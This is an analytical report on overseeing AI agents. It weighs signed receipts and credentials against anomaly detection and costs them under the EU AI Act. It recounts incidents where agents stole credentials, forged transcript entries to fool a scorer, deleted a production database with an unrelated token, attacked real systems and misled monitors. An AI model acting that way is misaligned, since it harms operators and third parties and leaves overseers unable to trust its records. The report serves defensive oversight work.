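Hugging Face then reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Many of the details came from the agents' own logs, according to the company's technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company recovered these logs from an outside computer that the agents had used as a base, and compared them with its own platform's logs. The agents had encoded much of their data, so a simple search of the logs revealed only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding it.

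These records didn't show who was responsible. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried it out but not which model had powered the system. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and asked for help revoking them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face replied that they were already revoked, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and an outside storage account also appeared in both investigations. The companies thus reconciled their independently kept records, but a week after the attack and partly by chance.

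### False entries in the transcripts

The agents also tampered with their transcripts. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read these to check how they had solved their tasks, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while another ran. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler false entries.

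OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This seems to conflict with the altered transcripts, but both accounts could be true if the agents falsified what the tools returned and the logs then recorded it accurately. As in the test with aider, a hash chain would not have exposed this, but a second record from outside the machine the agents controlled might have.

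The transcripts were also slightly incomplete. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board, looked in the transcripts for the actions that had produced them, and concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The gaps were partly due to computers resetting. OpenAI had copied the board on July 20, a day after agents regained administrator access, so the investigators could not rule out that agents had edited it, though they thought this unlikely.

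### Whether OpenAI's other safeguards would have helped

OpenAI ran the evaluation without the safeguards it applies to its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It claims those safeguards would have detected the incident, and gives two main pieces of evidence. In tests, its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work flagged the agents' high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested.

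The evidence about the filters is weak. ExploitGym tasks require attacking software, so a filter that flags attacks would also flag agents that were doing the task honestly. The result doesn't show that such a filter could pick out the agents that left the test environment. The experiments with the reviewing model are more relevant because they used runs from the incident. But OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it tested or how often the reviewing model flags harmless actions.

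OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it gives no test results. At the time of the incident, such monitoring focused on internal coding agents, not research workloads, so the 99.9% coverage of coding traffic that OpenAI had reported in March did not protect against the breach.

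The independent investigation offers only limited support, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside its scope and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Wijk and colleagues say the cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. They did not assess the monitor of agents' reasoning, but some of their findings make OpenAI's claim plausible. The agents often wrote openly that their actions were outside the task and rarely considered how to avoid detection by people.

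Other findings suggest that a monitor could have misjudged what it read. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, and it often uncritically adopted the agents' point of view. In one case an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The first analysis didn't make the deception clear, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

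An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on the June 27 alert. OpenAI's new rule for the most serious alerts applies default deny to the response. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

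## Which threats each strategy can handle

In July, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials, forged tokens, false transcript entries and folders they had permission to create. No single safeguard would have dealt with all four. Other threats come from people or from unintentional mistakes by agents. How much each strategy helps depends on what evidence a threat leaves and who can examine that evidence in time.

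### Impostors and stolen credentials

An impostor without credentials is the easiest case for positive attestation. If a criminal's program asks the bank for £4,200 but can't sign the request as the furniture maker's agent, the bank refuses, however ordinary the request looks. The impostor may then try to obtain a credential. Otsuka and colleagues describe how SPIRE, a program that issues short-lived credentials to other programs, guards against this. SPIRE checks properties of the requesting program, such as the user account it runs under and the hash of the software image it started from. It issues the credential only if these match the entry for that identity, so another program on the same machine can't get the agent's credential just by asking.

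This protection works only if the service checks every caller, and the scan that found no authentication on about 2,000 MCP servers suggests that many don't. It also relies on the operating system to report the program's properties correctly, so an intruder who controls the machine can defeat it. A service that doesn't check its callers can only look for unusual ones, such as a caller from an unfamiliar network.

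Many agents use bearer tokens, which work for any program that has a copy, so a thief with a copied token passes the check on the caller. A standard called DPoP makes a copied token useless by itself. The agent creates a pair of keys, and the issuer ties the token to the public key. The agent signs every request with the private key, and the service checks both the token and the signature. A thief who finds the token in a log file can't produce the signature. But an intruder on the agent's own machine might copy the private key too, or make the agent's software sign requests.

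Once a thief can produce genuine signatures, the overseer has to rely on detection, which works only if the thief behaves differently from the legitimate agent. The bank might notice 300 payments in an hour from an agent that usually makes 40 a month. But some behavior that would be suspicious in a person is normal for software. Otsuka and colleagues point out that hundreds of copies of an agent can run at once with the same credential, so simultaneous use from several machines does not necessarily mean theft. After an alarm, the issuer can use a protocol called CAEP to immediately tell subscribed services to stop accepting the credential.

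### Operators who edit logs

Suppose a bug made the payments agent choose the wrong account, and the software company that runs the agent wants to hide this. The company could replace the account number in its log with the old one. A detector that reads the log would then find a routine payment. A clumsy edit might leave odd gaps or timestamps, but a careful operator can make the false record look normal.

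The bank's receipt would expose the change, and so would a hash stored by a witness if the company edited the log afterward. Positive attestation therefore works against a dishonest operator if an independent party signs or stores something at the time of the action and somebody later compares the records. The same applies to agents that falsify records, as OpenAI's did.

### Instructions planted in an agent's inputs

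*Owner-Harm* (2026) is a threat model for agents that harm the people who deploy them. It separates harm that an agent causes directly from harm that an outsider causes by manipulating the agent through prompt injection. The agent's credential is genuine in both cases, so the useful evidence is the source of each instruction and value, which CaMeL's tags record.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a safeguard called auto mode that works without this evidence. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a second model judges risky tool calls before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files and web pages that the agent read, because an attacker may have written them. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to make a bad decision. If a file contains instructions to send passwords to an outside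 address, the second model can block the call without seeing the file, because the user didn't ask to send passwords anywhere.

The drawback is that the second model can't determine where a value came from. For the tampered invoice, it would receive a request to pay the timber merchant and a £4,200 payment to that merchant, but nothing showing that the account number came from an email.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test, commissioned by Anthropic, of 72 planted-instruction attacks with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the detector, because on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the extra safeguards off. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol give a clearer comparison, succeeding 19.03% of the time with full access and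 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review of actions.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

An agent can also do serious damage without an attacker. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

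1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate area for testing.
2. It found that a credential didn't match, and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which contained the production database.

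The deletion took nine seconds. The volume's backups also appeared to be gone, and PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway later restored the data from separate disaster backups.

The deletion request passed every check Railway made. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, confirms that the request was authenticated and that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The agent acted within the token's permissions, although nobody at PocketOS had meant to let it delete anything. A signed receipt would have accurately recorded the deletion as authorized, but checking the request against the agent's task would have blocked it.

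Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A token for the staging environment alone would have protected the production database. But Crane needed a token for managing domains, and these limits control which resources a token can reach, not which operations it permits, so even a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the volume.

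PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Whether or not its explanation is accurate, the written rules didn't prevent the deletion.

Before the command ran, a detector could have noticed the search for other tokens after a login problem, the token from an unrelated file, or the deletion that nobody had requested. Anthropic's auto mode has rules against searching for spare credentials and destroying data, but it was not protecting this agent, which ran in Cursor. Auto mode might have missed the search anyway, because it lets ordinary file reading and text searches through without review. The deletion command would have reached the second model, with no user request to justify it.

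Even so, the second model might have allowed it. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, auto mode let 17% of the actions through. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Auto mode also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

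Crane wanted a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete. That would help only if the person confirming read the request. In another Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their routine approval requests, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than Crane would have been with PocketOS's database.

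Railway (2026) responded by adding a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, matching the delay already on its website. Crane had noticed the deletion and contacted Railway within ten minutes, which would have been early enough to stop a delayed deletion.

An agent can also harm people other than its user. *AI Safety* (2026), which classifies failures in recent AI incidents, describes a gym-booking agent that cancelled another customer's reservation to move its user up a waitlist, using operations that the gym's normal interface didn't show. The gym could have prevented this by checking who owned the booking.

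### Security tests with a false premise

In the four incidents where Claude models broke into real systems, they were following an authorized instruction from Anthropic to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models were also told, incorrectly, that they had no internet access. In July, Anthropic attributed this error to a misunderstanding with its testing partner.

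A signed record of these tests would have correctly shown an approved model, an approved test and an instruction from Anthropic, but not that the statement about the internet was false. Detecting that required evidence about the environment, such as the result of trying to reach an outside address just before the test began. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the instructions also didn't say which systems the models could attack, so there was no list of targets to check an action against. A firewall that allowed connections only to the exercise's machines would have enforced both the isolation and such a list. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked.

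The models responded to the false premise in different ways:

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
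- **An internal research model** broke into outside systems, believing that it was in a copy of the whole internet. It stopped when it realized that the systems were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** made its target unreachable by mistake and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into another organization's machine.

Anthropic at first saw the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It changed its view after finding that the models had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real. Researchers showed the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

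Anthropic also replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. This supports the lesson from PocketOS that a limit is more reliable when software outside the model enforces it.

### Can attestation address intent?

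A misaligned agent that stays within its permissions is harder to handle, because it may hold a valid credential and make only calls that its owner approved in general. Otsuka and colleagues correctly argue that existing proofs of identity, code and authorization don't show why an agent acted. The payments agent's signature is equally valid whether the agent is trying to help the furniture maker or to ruin it.

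But an overseer can limit the damage from a bad motive without knowing what the motive is. Suppose the payments agent can pay only the 40 accounts in the supplier file, and no more than £10,000 a month. A misaligned agent could pay the wrong supplier, pay one twice or pay nobody, but it could not pay an account of its own or exceed the monthly limit. These limits work even against a motive that nobody has thought of, as long as other software enforces them and the agent can't edit the supplier file.

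Narrow permissions help less when useful and harmful work need the same access. An agent that writes software needs permission to change code, which also lets it add a subtle flaw. An agent that summarizes complaints has to decide what to leave out, so it can leave out something important. OpenAI's agents used their permission to create folders to exchange messages. The protection from narrow permissions depends on how much harm an agent can do with the fewest permissions its job requires. An agent that pays bills may be able to lose a few thousand pounds, but the harm from one that maintains a bank's software could be enormous.

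There is little direct evidence on agents that pursue goals of their own, so researchers test detectors on constructed attacks. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it didn't currently see such agents in practice, and it found no such goals in the four incidents. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into real coding sessions, and auto mode missed 12% of them, or 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Many of the attacks were more openly malicious than a careful misaligned agent would need to be, so auto mode may miss a larger share of attacks by careful agents, which worry overseers most.

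### Can detection catch new kinds of harm?

The usual argument for anomaly detection is that it can catch harm nobody anticipated. The TanStack attack supports this, since a scanner flagged malicious packages that carried valid provenance. But those packages looked different from TanStack's normal releases. A detector will flag harmful and harmless actions at the same rate if they produce the same observations.

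This can be made exact. Let d be the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. For any set of observations, compare the probability that a harmful action produces one of them with the probability that a harmless action does. Let D be the largest such difference. The observations that make a detector raise an alarm are one of these sets, so

d − f ≤ D

If D is 0.05 and the overseer can tolerate a false alarm rate of 0.1%, no detector can catch more than 5.1% of the harmful actions. A better model can't exceed this limit, so the overseer has to collect more information, such as the source of an account number or the agent's written reasoning.

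More information can also mislead a detector. Anthropic tested two of its monitoring systems, auto mode and an offline monitor, on transcripts from three of the incidents. The offline monitor normally receives the agent's reasoning, but auto mode doesn't.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions with the reasoning, about 50% without it |
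| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident with the reasoning, nothing without it |

Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, which persuaded the offline monitor that its actions were harmless. The monitor did far better without this reasoning. The research model's reasoning, however, helped the monitor. The model's actions looked like a normal security exercise, and the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't noticed and described the harm. Anthropic suggests that the rest of the transcript may not have contained enough evidence that anyone was harmed.

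Anthropic says that newer monitors, which it built to block escapes from test environments, reliably catch the behavior in these incidents. That is encouraging for similar cases but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, because Anthropic already knew what behavior to look for.

### Agents outside the recorded systems

An employee may run an agent on a personal account, or a criminal may run one on a rented server, and neither agent has to produce receipts or send transcripts to a monitor. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which organizations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern their agents but actively monitored or secured an average of only 47.1% of them.

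Positive attestation can still keep such an agent out of services that require proof from every caller. The bank can refuse the agent's unsigned request without knowing that the agent exists. But the agent can use any service that requires no proof, and if an employee gives it a valid password, it can also use many services that do require proof.

Detection works only if the agent touches something that somebody monitors. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study of tracing agents to their owners, gives the example of a browsing agent that follows a planted instruction and starts sending out data. The owner of the affected system can see the unusual requests, but still has to find out whose agent is making them. The furniture maker might notice unexplained network traffic or a message to the fake customer on its list. If an agent runs entirely on somebody else's computer and uses only services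 that keep no records, neither strategy has any evidence to use.

### The seven threats compared

| Threat | Positive attestation | Anomaly detection | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor without credentials | Strong: the service refuses the request | Useful mainly where nobody checks callers | The service checks every caller |
| Stolen credentials | Strong if each request needs a key that the thief lacks | Can notice unusual use | The key is safe, or the thief behaves differently from the agent |
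| Operator who edits logs | Strong with outside signatures or stored hashes | Weak if it reads only the edited log | An independent party holds evidence, and somebody compares it |
| Planted instructions | Strong if checks cover the source of each instruction and value | Good when the resulting action looks wrong | Somebody chose the right trusted sources, or the action departs from the request |
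| Error within permissions | Weak unless checks cover the exact task | Can block an obviously destructive action | The check or alarm comes before irreversible harm |
| Misaligned agent within permissions | Can't verify the motive, but can limit the damage | Can help if actions or reasoning reveal the harm | The job needs few dangerous permissions, or the agent leaves an observable difference |
| Agent outside the recorded systems | Can keep it out of services that require proof | Can find traces in other records | The agent has to use a service that checks or records it |

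## What each strategy costs, and how the two are combined

Most overseers face several of these threats at once, which is a reason to use both strategies. How much of each they can afford depends on six kinds of cost:

| Cost | Positive attestation | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Tiny for signatures, large for rerunning a model | Small for a simple baseline, large for a language model that judges every action |
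| Delay | Under a millisecond for a signature, hours if a person has to approve | None if the detector works afterwards, over half a second if a model judges first |
| Human review | Approving requests and finding missing proof | Investigating alarms |
| Integration | Other companies may have to take part | The operator can install it alone |
| Privacy | Hashes limit what a receipt reveals, but a public log exposes some patterns of use | The detector usually needs the full text |
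| Legitimate work blocked | Any action whose proof is missing | Harmless actions that a false alarm stops |

Delay matters most for agents that work quickly. A service can answer the agent first and submit the receipt to a log afterwards, so signing adds only about half a millisecond. Having a language model approve each action beforehand would add roughly 30 seconds to a task with 50 tool calls. The same model can review the calls later without delaying the agent, but then it can't prevent a bad payment. People cause the longest delays. If a clerk has to phone the timber merchant about a new account, the payment may wait until the next day.

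Receipts expose less than transcripts, but Figuera acknowledges that anyone who has an agent's token can hash it and search the log for all of that agent's Sello receipts. The furniture maker's bank could therefore discover that the agent also uses a rival bank, and how often. A separate token for each service would prevent this but would give the owner more tokens to manage. A detector is usually more intrusive, because it reads emails, invoices and customer details. If an outside company runs the detector, the furniture maker loses control of all that information.

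Both strategies can block useful work. CaMeL completed only 30% of harmless tasks in one comparison, although other defenses of its kind did much better. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls.

### A budget for 100,000 actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day. Suppose also that each action produces one receipt, which software checks, and that a language model judges every action as well.

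| Work | Basis | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| Creating receipts | 0.45 milliseconds each, from Figuera's benchmark | 45 seconds |
| Checking receipts | 0.32 milliseconds each, from the same benchmark | 32 seconds |
| Judging actions with a language model | 0.56 to 0.74 seconds each, from Advani's tests | 15 to 20 hours |
| Reviewing alarms | Assumption: 0.1% of actions flagged, ten minutes each | 17 hours |
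| Finding missing proof | Assumption: 0.2% of actions lack it, five minutes each | 17 hours |

The receipts would take up about 47 megabytes a day, or 8.5 gigabytes over six months. The judging time is a rough estimate because it applies Advani's timing for whole runs to single actions. A company could cut the judging to about an hour by judging whole sessions of 20 actions each. The small network that Advani trained could judge all 100,000 actions separately in 54 minutes on a graphics chip, or in about four and a half hours on an ordinary processor.

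Human review costs much more than computing. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs £30, each judgment uses 2,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost £0.20, reviewing the alarms would cost £500 a day and the judging £40. The signatures would cost less than a penny, at a few pence per hour of processor time.

Review time depends heavily on the alert rate. If the monitor flagged 1% of actions, reviewers would need 167 hours a day, which is the work of about 21 people. At 0.01%, one person could do the review in about 1.7 hours a day.

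The last row of the table shows that positive attestation may need as many people as detection does, even though the signatures take almost no resources. Someone has to decide what to do when, for example, a legitimate supplier has changed banks and the new account isn't in the supplier file. The two assumed rates are only illustrations, and the real ones could easily be ten times higher or lower, depending on how varied the agents' work is and how well the company keeps its files.

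### Who pays

The budget leaves out the work of setting everything up. For receipts from receiving services, much of that work falls on a party that gains little. To issue Sello receipts, the bank would have to protect a signing key, get the matching public key into a registry, change its payment software and submit entries to a log, but the furniture maker would get most of the benefit. The bank already keeps its own records for disputes, and a signed receipt could become evidence against it. The bank might welcome proof that it carried out exactly the request it received, but that is probably not enough to justify the work.

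An operator can buy detection without anyone else's agreement. Figuera describes a market of products, such as Langfuse and LangSmith, that collect traces from inside the agent's software or from the operator's own systems. A monitor can read these traces without the bank changing anything. The operator pays for the monitor and the reviewers, and also benefits when they prevent an expensive mistake. This makes detection easier to adopt, but the operator still controls the threshold, the alarms and the underlying records.

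Figuera suggests three things that could persuade services to issue receipts:

- **A legal requirement.** Regulators could specify a receipt format that companies have to use.
- **A link to payment.** A payment system for agents could pay only the services that issue receipts.
- **Higher prices.** Customers could pay more for services that issue receipts.

Tying payment to receipts looks the most promising because a service that refused to issue them would lose money at once, but it requires a payment system powerful enough to impose the rule. Higher prices would work slowly because customers would first have to understand what a receipt is worth. A very large customer could also require receipts in its contracts, but a furniture maker can't demand them from its bank.

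### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, already requires logs for "high-risk" systems. Most of these either have a sensitive use listed in Annex III or are part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives examples such as scoring credit applications, filtering résumés and triaging emergency calls. An agent that only pays a furniture maker's suppliers probably isn't high-risk, but one that decides which customers can buy on credit might be.

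The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to one of three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer monitor how the system operates

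The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organization that uses it. In the invoice example, the software company is probably the provider and the furniture maker is probably the deployer.

Article 12 requires specific log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not specify whether logs must include a tool call's arguments, the source of an account number or the person who approved a payment.

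Article 19, which activemind.legal reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, though a deployer has no logs to keep if the provider holds them all. Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities.

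The legal minimum of six months for keeping records may be too short for misconduct that is hard to notice. Anthropic found the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents about seven months after it happened, and a company that kept records for only six months could already have deleted the evidence.

None of the three articles requires hashes, signatures or any other form of tamper-evidence, so an ordinary file that the software company can edit could satisfy them. Such a log can still be useful if it agrees with the bank's separate records, although by itself it would prove little in a dispute with the software company. Help Net Security's piece goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if its owner could have changed it silently. Its writer is developing a product that signs agents' logs.

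These duties don't apply yet. For Annex III systems they were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July without rewording Articles 12, 19 or 26. The new dates are:

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

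The duties apply to other high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. The European Union also told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product-safety laws give equal or better protection. For products covered by those laws, the Commission may limit some duties, possibly including those in Articles 12 and 19.

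Technical standards could eventually require more. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither of the two logging standards relevant to Article 12, one European and one international, was final. The international draft addresses security and privacy, and its European version is planned for publication in June 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, 2025).

Figuera presents Sello as a natural way to meet the Act's logging duties. Sello would produce stronger evidence than the Act's articles require, but those articles put no duty on the bank, which is neither the provider nor the deployer of the furniture maker's agent. So although the law gives operators a reason to keep logs, receiving services like the bank have no legal reason to sign receipts.

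### Detectors that read receipts

One way to combine the strategies is to give the detector signed receipts, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own log. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes such a system. A wrapper around the agent's tools captures each call, and a separate service signs a receipt with the tool's name, the time and hashes of the arguments and result. Small "audit agents" compare the receipts with a file that specifies the agent's goals, forbidden actions and limits. They use fixed rules, a trained classifier and a check on whether the agent's explanations fit its task.

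The detector can identify a call to a forbidden tool from the tool's name alone. It needs the request's text as well as the hashes to detect a new account number, so the operator has to supply the full request along with the receipt. The detector can check the request against the receipt's hash before analyzing it.

This protects only what the receipts cover. If the bank signs them, they cover the payment request but not the agent's reasoning or the email it read. Gupta's wrapper covers more tools, but its receipts come from the operator's side.

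### When an agent's report and the receipts disagree

A mismatch between the agent's report and the receipts can serve as an alarm. Suppose the agent paid the criminal but reported a payment to the timber merchant's old account. The hash of the reported request would differ from the hash in the bank's receipt. Software can detect the mismatch without a baseline of normal behavior, so a new model or task doesn't make the detector out of date. The comparison by Dai and colleagues caught 64 of 66 altered records, which suggests that the method can work well when the second record is independent.

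A reported call can lack a receipt for an innocent reason, so Figuera goes too far in writing that either the agent is lying or the service is colluding when this happens. If one call in 1,000 innocently lacked a receipt, then 100,000 calls would produce 100 false alarms, which is as many alarms as the budget allows. Software could settle many of them by waiting an hour or looking for a timeout.

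The opposite mismatch, a receipt for a call that the agent didn't report, is stronger evidence of a problem. The service has signed a statement that the call took place, so the agent's log is probably incomplete or false. In the original invoice fraud, however, there would be no mismatch, because the agent would truthfully report paying the new account and the bank's receipt would match.

### Extra proof for risky actions

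The tampered payment is a better case for a system that asks for more proof when an action is risky. At five minutes each, confirming 100,000 actions a day would take more than 8,000 hours of human work, while confirming only one in 1,000 of them would take about eight hours.

Overseers can choose these actions with a fixed rule. The furniture maker could require a phone call to the supplier, using a number already on file, before the first payment to any new account. The £4,200 payment would wait for that call, and the timber merchant would say that its account hadn't changed.

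A detector can also choose which payments get the extra check. A false alarm then does less harm, because an honest supplier can confirm the change and get paid without an investigation. However, the detector will miss some harmful actions, and those will never get the extra check. If the detector selected 90% of frauds and the extra check stopped 95% of those, the system would stop about 86% of frauds, compared with 95% if every payment were checked.

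The extra proof has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control. In Gupta's design, when an action is suspicious or high-risk, the system challenges the agent to explain how it fits the agent's goals, then signs and records the answer. The signature proves that the agent gave the explanation, but not that the explanation is true. The payments agent would say that the merchant had changed banks, because it read that in the invoice. A misaligned agent could invent a convincing reason. Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning misled a monitor even though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

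### The Verifiability-First experiment

Gupta tested the combined system in 150 episodes. The agents ran on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and could search, run code and edit files. Gupta compared the system with simple monitoring of logs and with a baseline that had no verifier:

| System | Time to detect | Time from detection to remedy | Actions fully traced | False alarm rate |
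|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 35.4 s | 18.9 s | 62% of episodes | 15% |
| Log monitoring | 21.8 s | 11.3 s | 73% | 12% |
| Combined system | 11.9 s | 9.2 s | 85% | 9% |

Gupta then removed one part at a time. Detection took 13.4 seconds longer without the signed receipts, 9.8 seconds longer without the audit agents and 7.1 seconds longer without the challenges. Removing the receipts also reduced tracing the most, by 21 percentage points. Taken at face value, these results mean the detector depended heavily on good records.

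The experiment is weak evidence, because the paper's text and tables disagree:

| Result | In the text | In the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in detection time compared with log monitoring | 12.4% | About 45% (from 21.8 s to 11.9 s) |
| False alarm rate | Under 7% | 9% |
| Time from detection to remedy | About six seconds | 9.2 seconds |

Gupta also does not report a detection rate, and the time to detect is incomplete without one. A system that caught a few obvious cases in seconds and missed all the others would have a very short average detection time. The removal test also has an odd result: without receipts, the system would take 25.3 seconds to detect misconduct, which is slower than ordinary log monitoring even though the system still has its audit agents. Gupta does not explain why.

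Gupta considers the 9% false alarm rate acceptable because the system is meant to favor early detection over precision. But if that rate applied to each action, a company with 100,000 harmless actions a day would get 9,000 false alarms, which would take 1,500 hours to review at ten minutes each. The effect on speed is more encouraging, since the agents' running time rose by less than 6.5% on average.

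Gupta also claims that an agent can't act undetected because every valid tool call passes through the wrapper. Since the test agents could run code, the claim holds only if the wrapper or a sandbox also controls what the code does.

### One log, one key or one operator

Two safeguards protect much less than they seem to if the same failure can disable both. Suppose attestation and detection each miss 10% of attacks, independently of each other. Together they would miss only 1%. Now suppose 5% of attacks also take control of a log that both safeguards rely on, and these attacks always succeed. The combined system would then miss about 6% of attacks, most of them because of the shared log.

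A shared signing key creates the same problem. Gupta's signing service runs locally, so an intruder who took over the computer might be able to copy the key and sign false receipts, which the audit agents would treat as facts. In July, OpenAI's agents copied Artifactory's signing key and read credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, which shows that one break-in can threaten both kinds of safeguard.

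Sello doesn't rely on the operator, but it has other weak points. A single organization signs the registry of services' public keys, and anyone who controlled that organization's signing key could list false keys. Owners may use a saved copy of the registry for up to 24 hours, so a revoked key can keep working for up to a day. If an owner loses the private key that decrypts receipts, neither the owner nor a detector that depends on the receipts can read the old ones again.

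If the software company runs the gateway, stores the log, sets the monitor's threshold and reviews the alarms, the furniture maker still has to trust it. The furniture maker could reduce this dependence by getting receipts from the bank and hiring another company to run the detector. That would require more integration, and the other company would be able to read the furniture maker's invoices.
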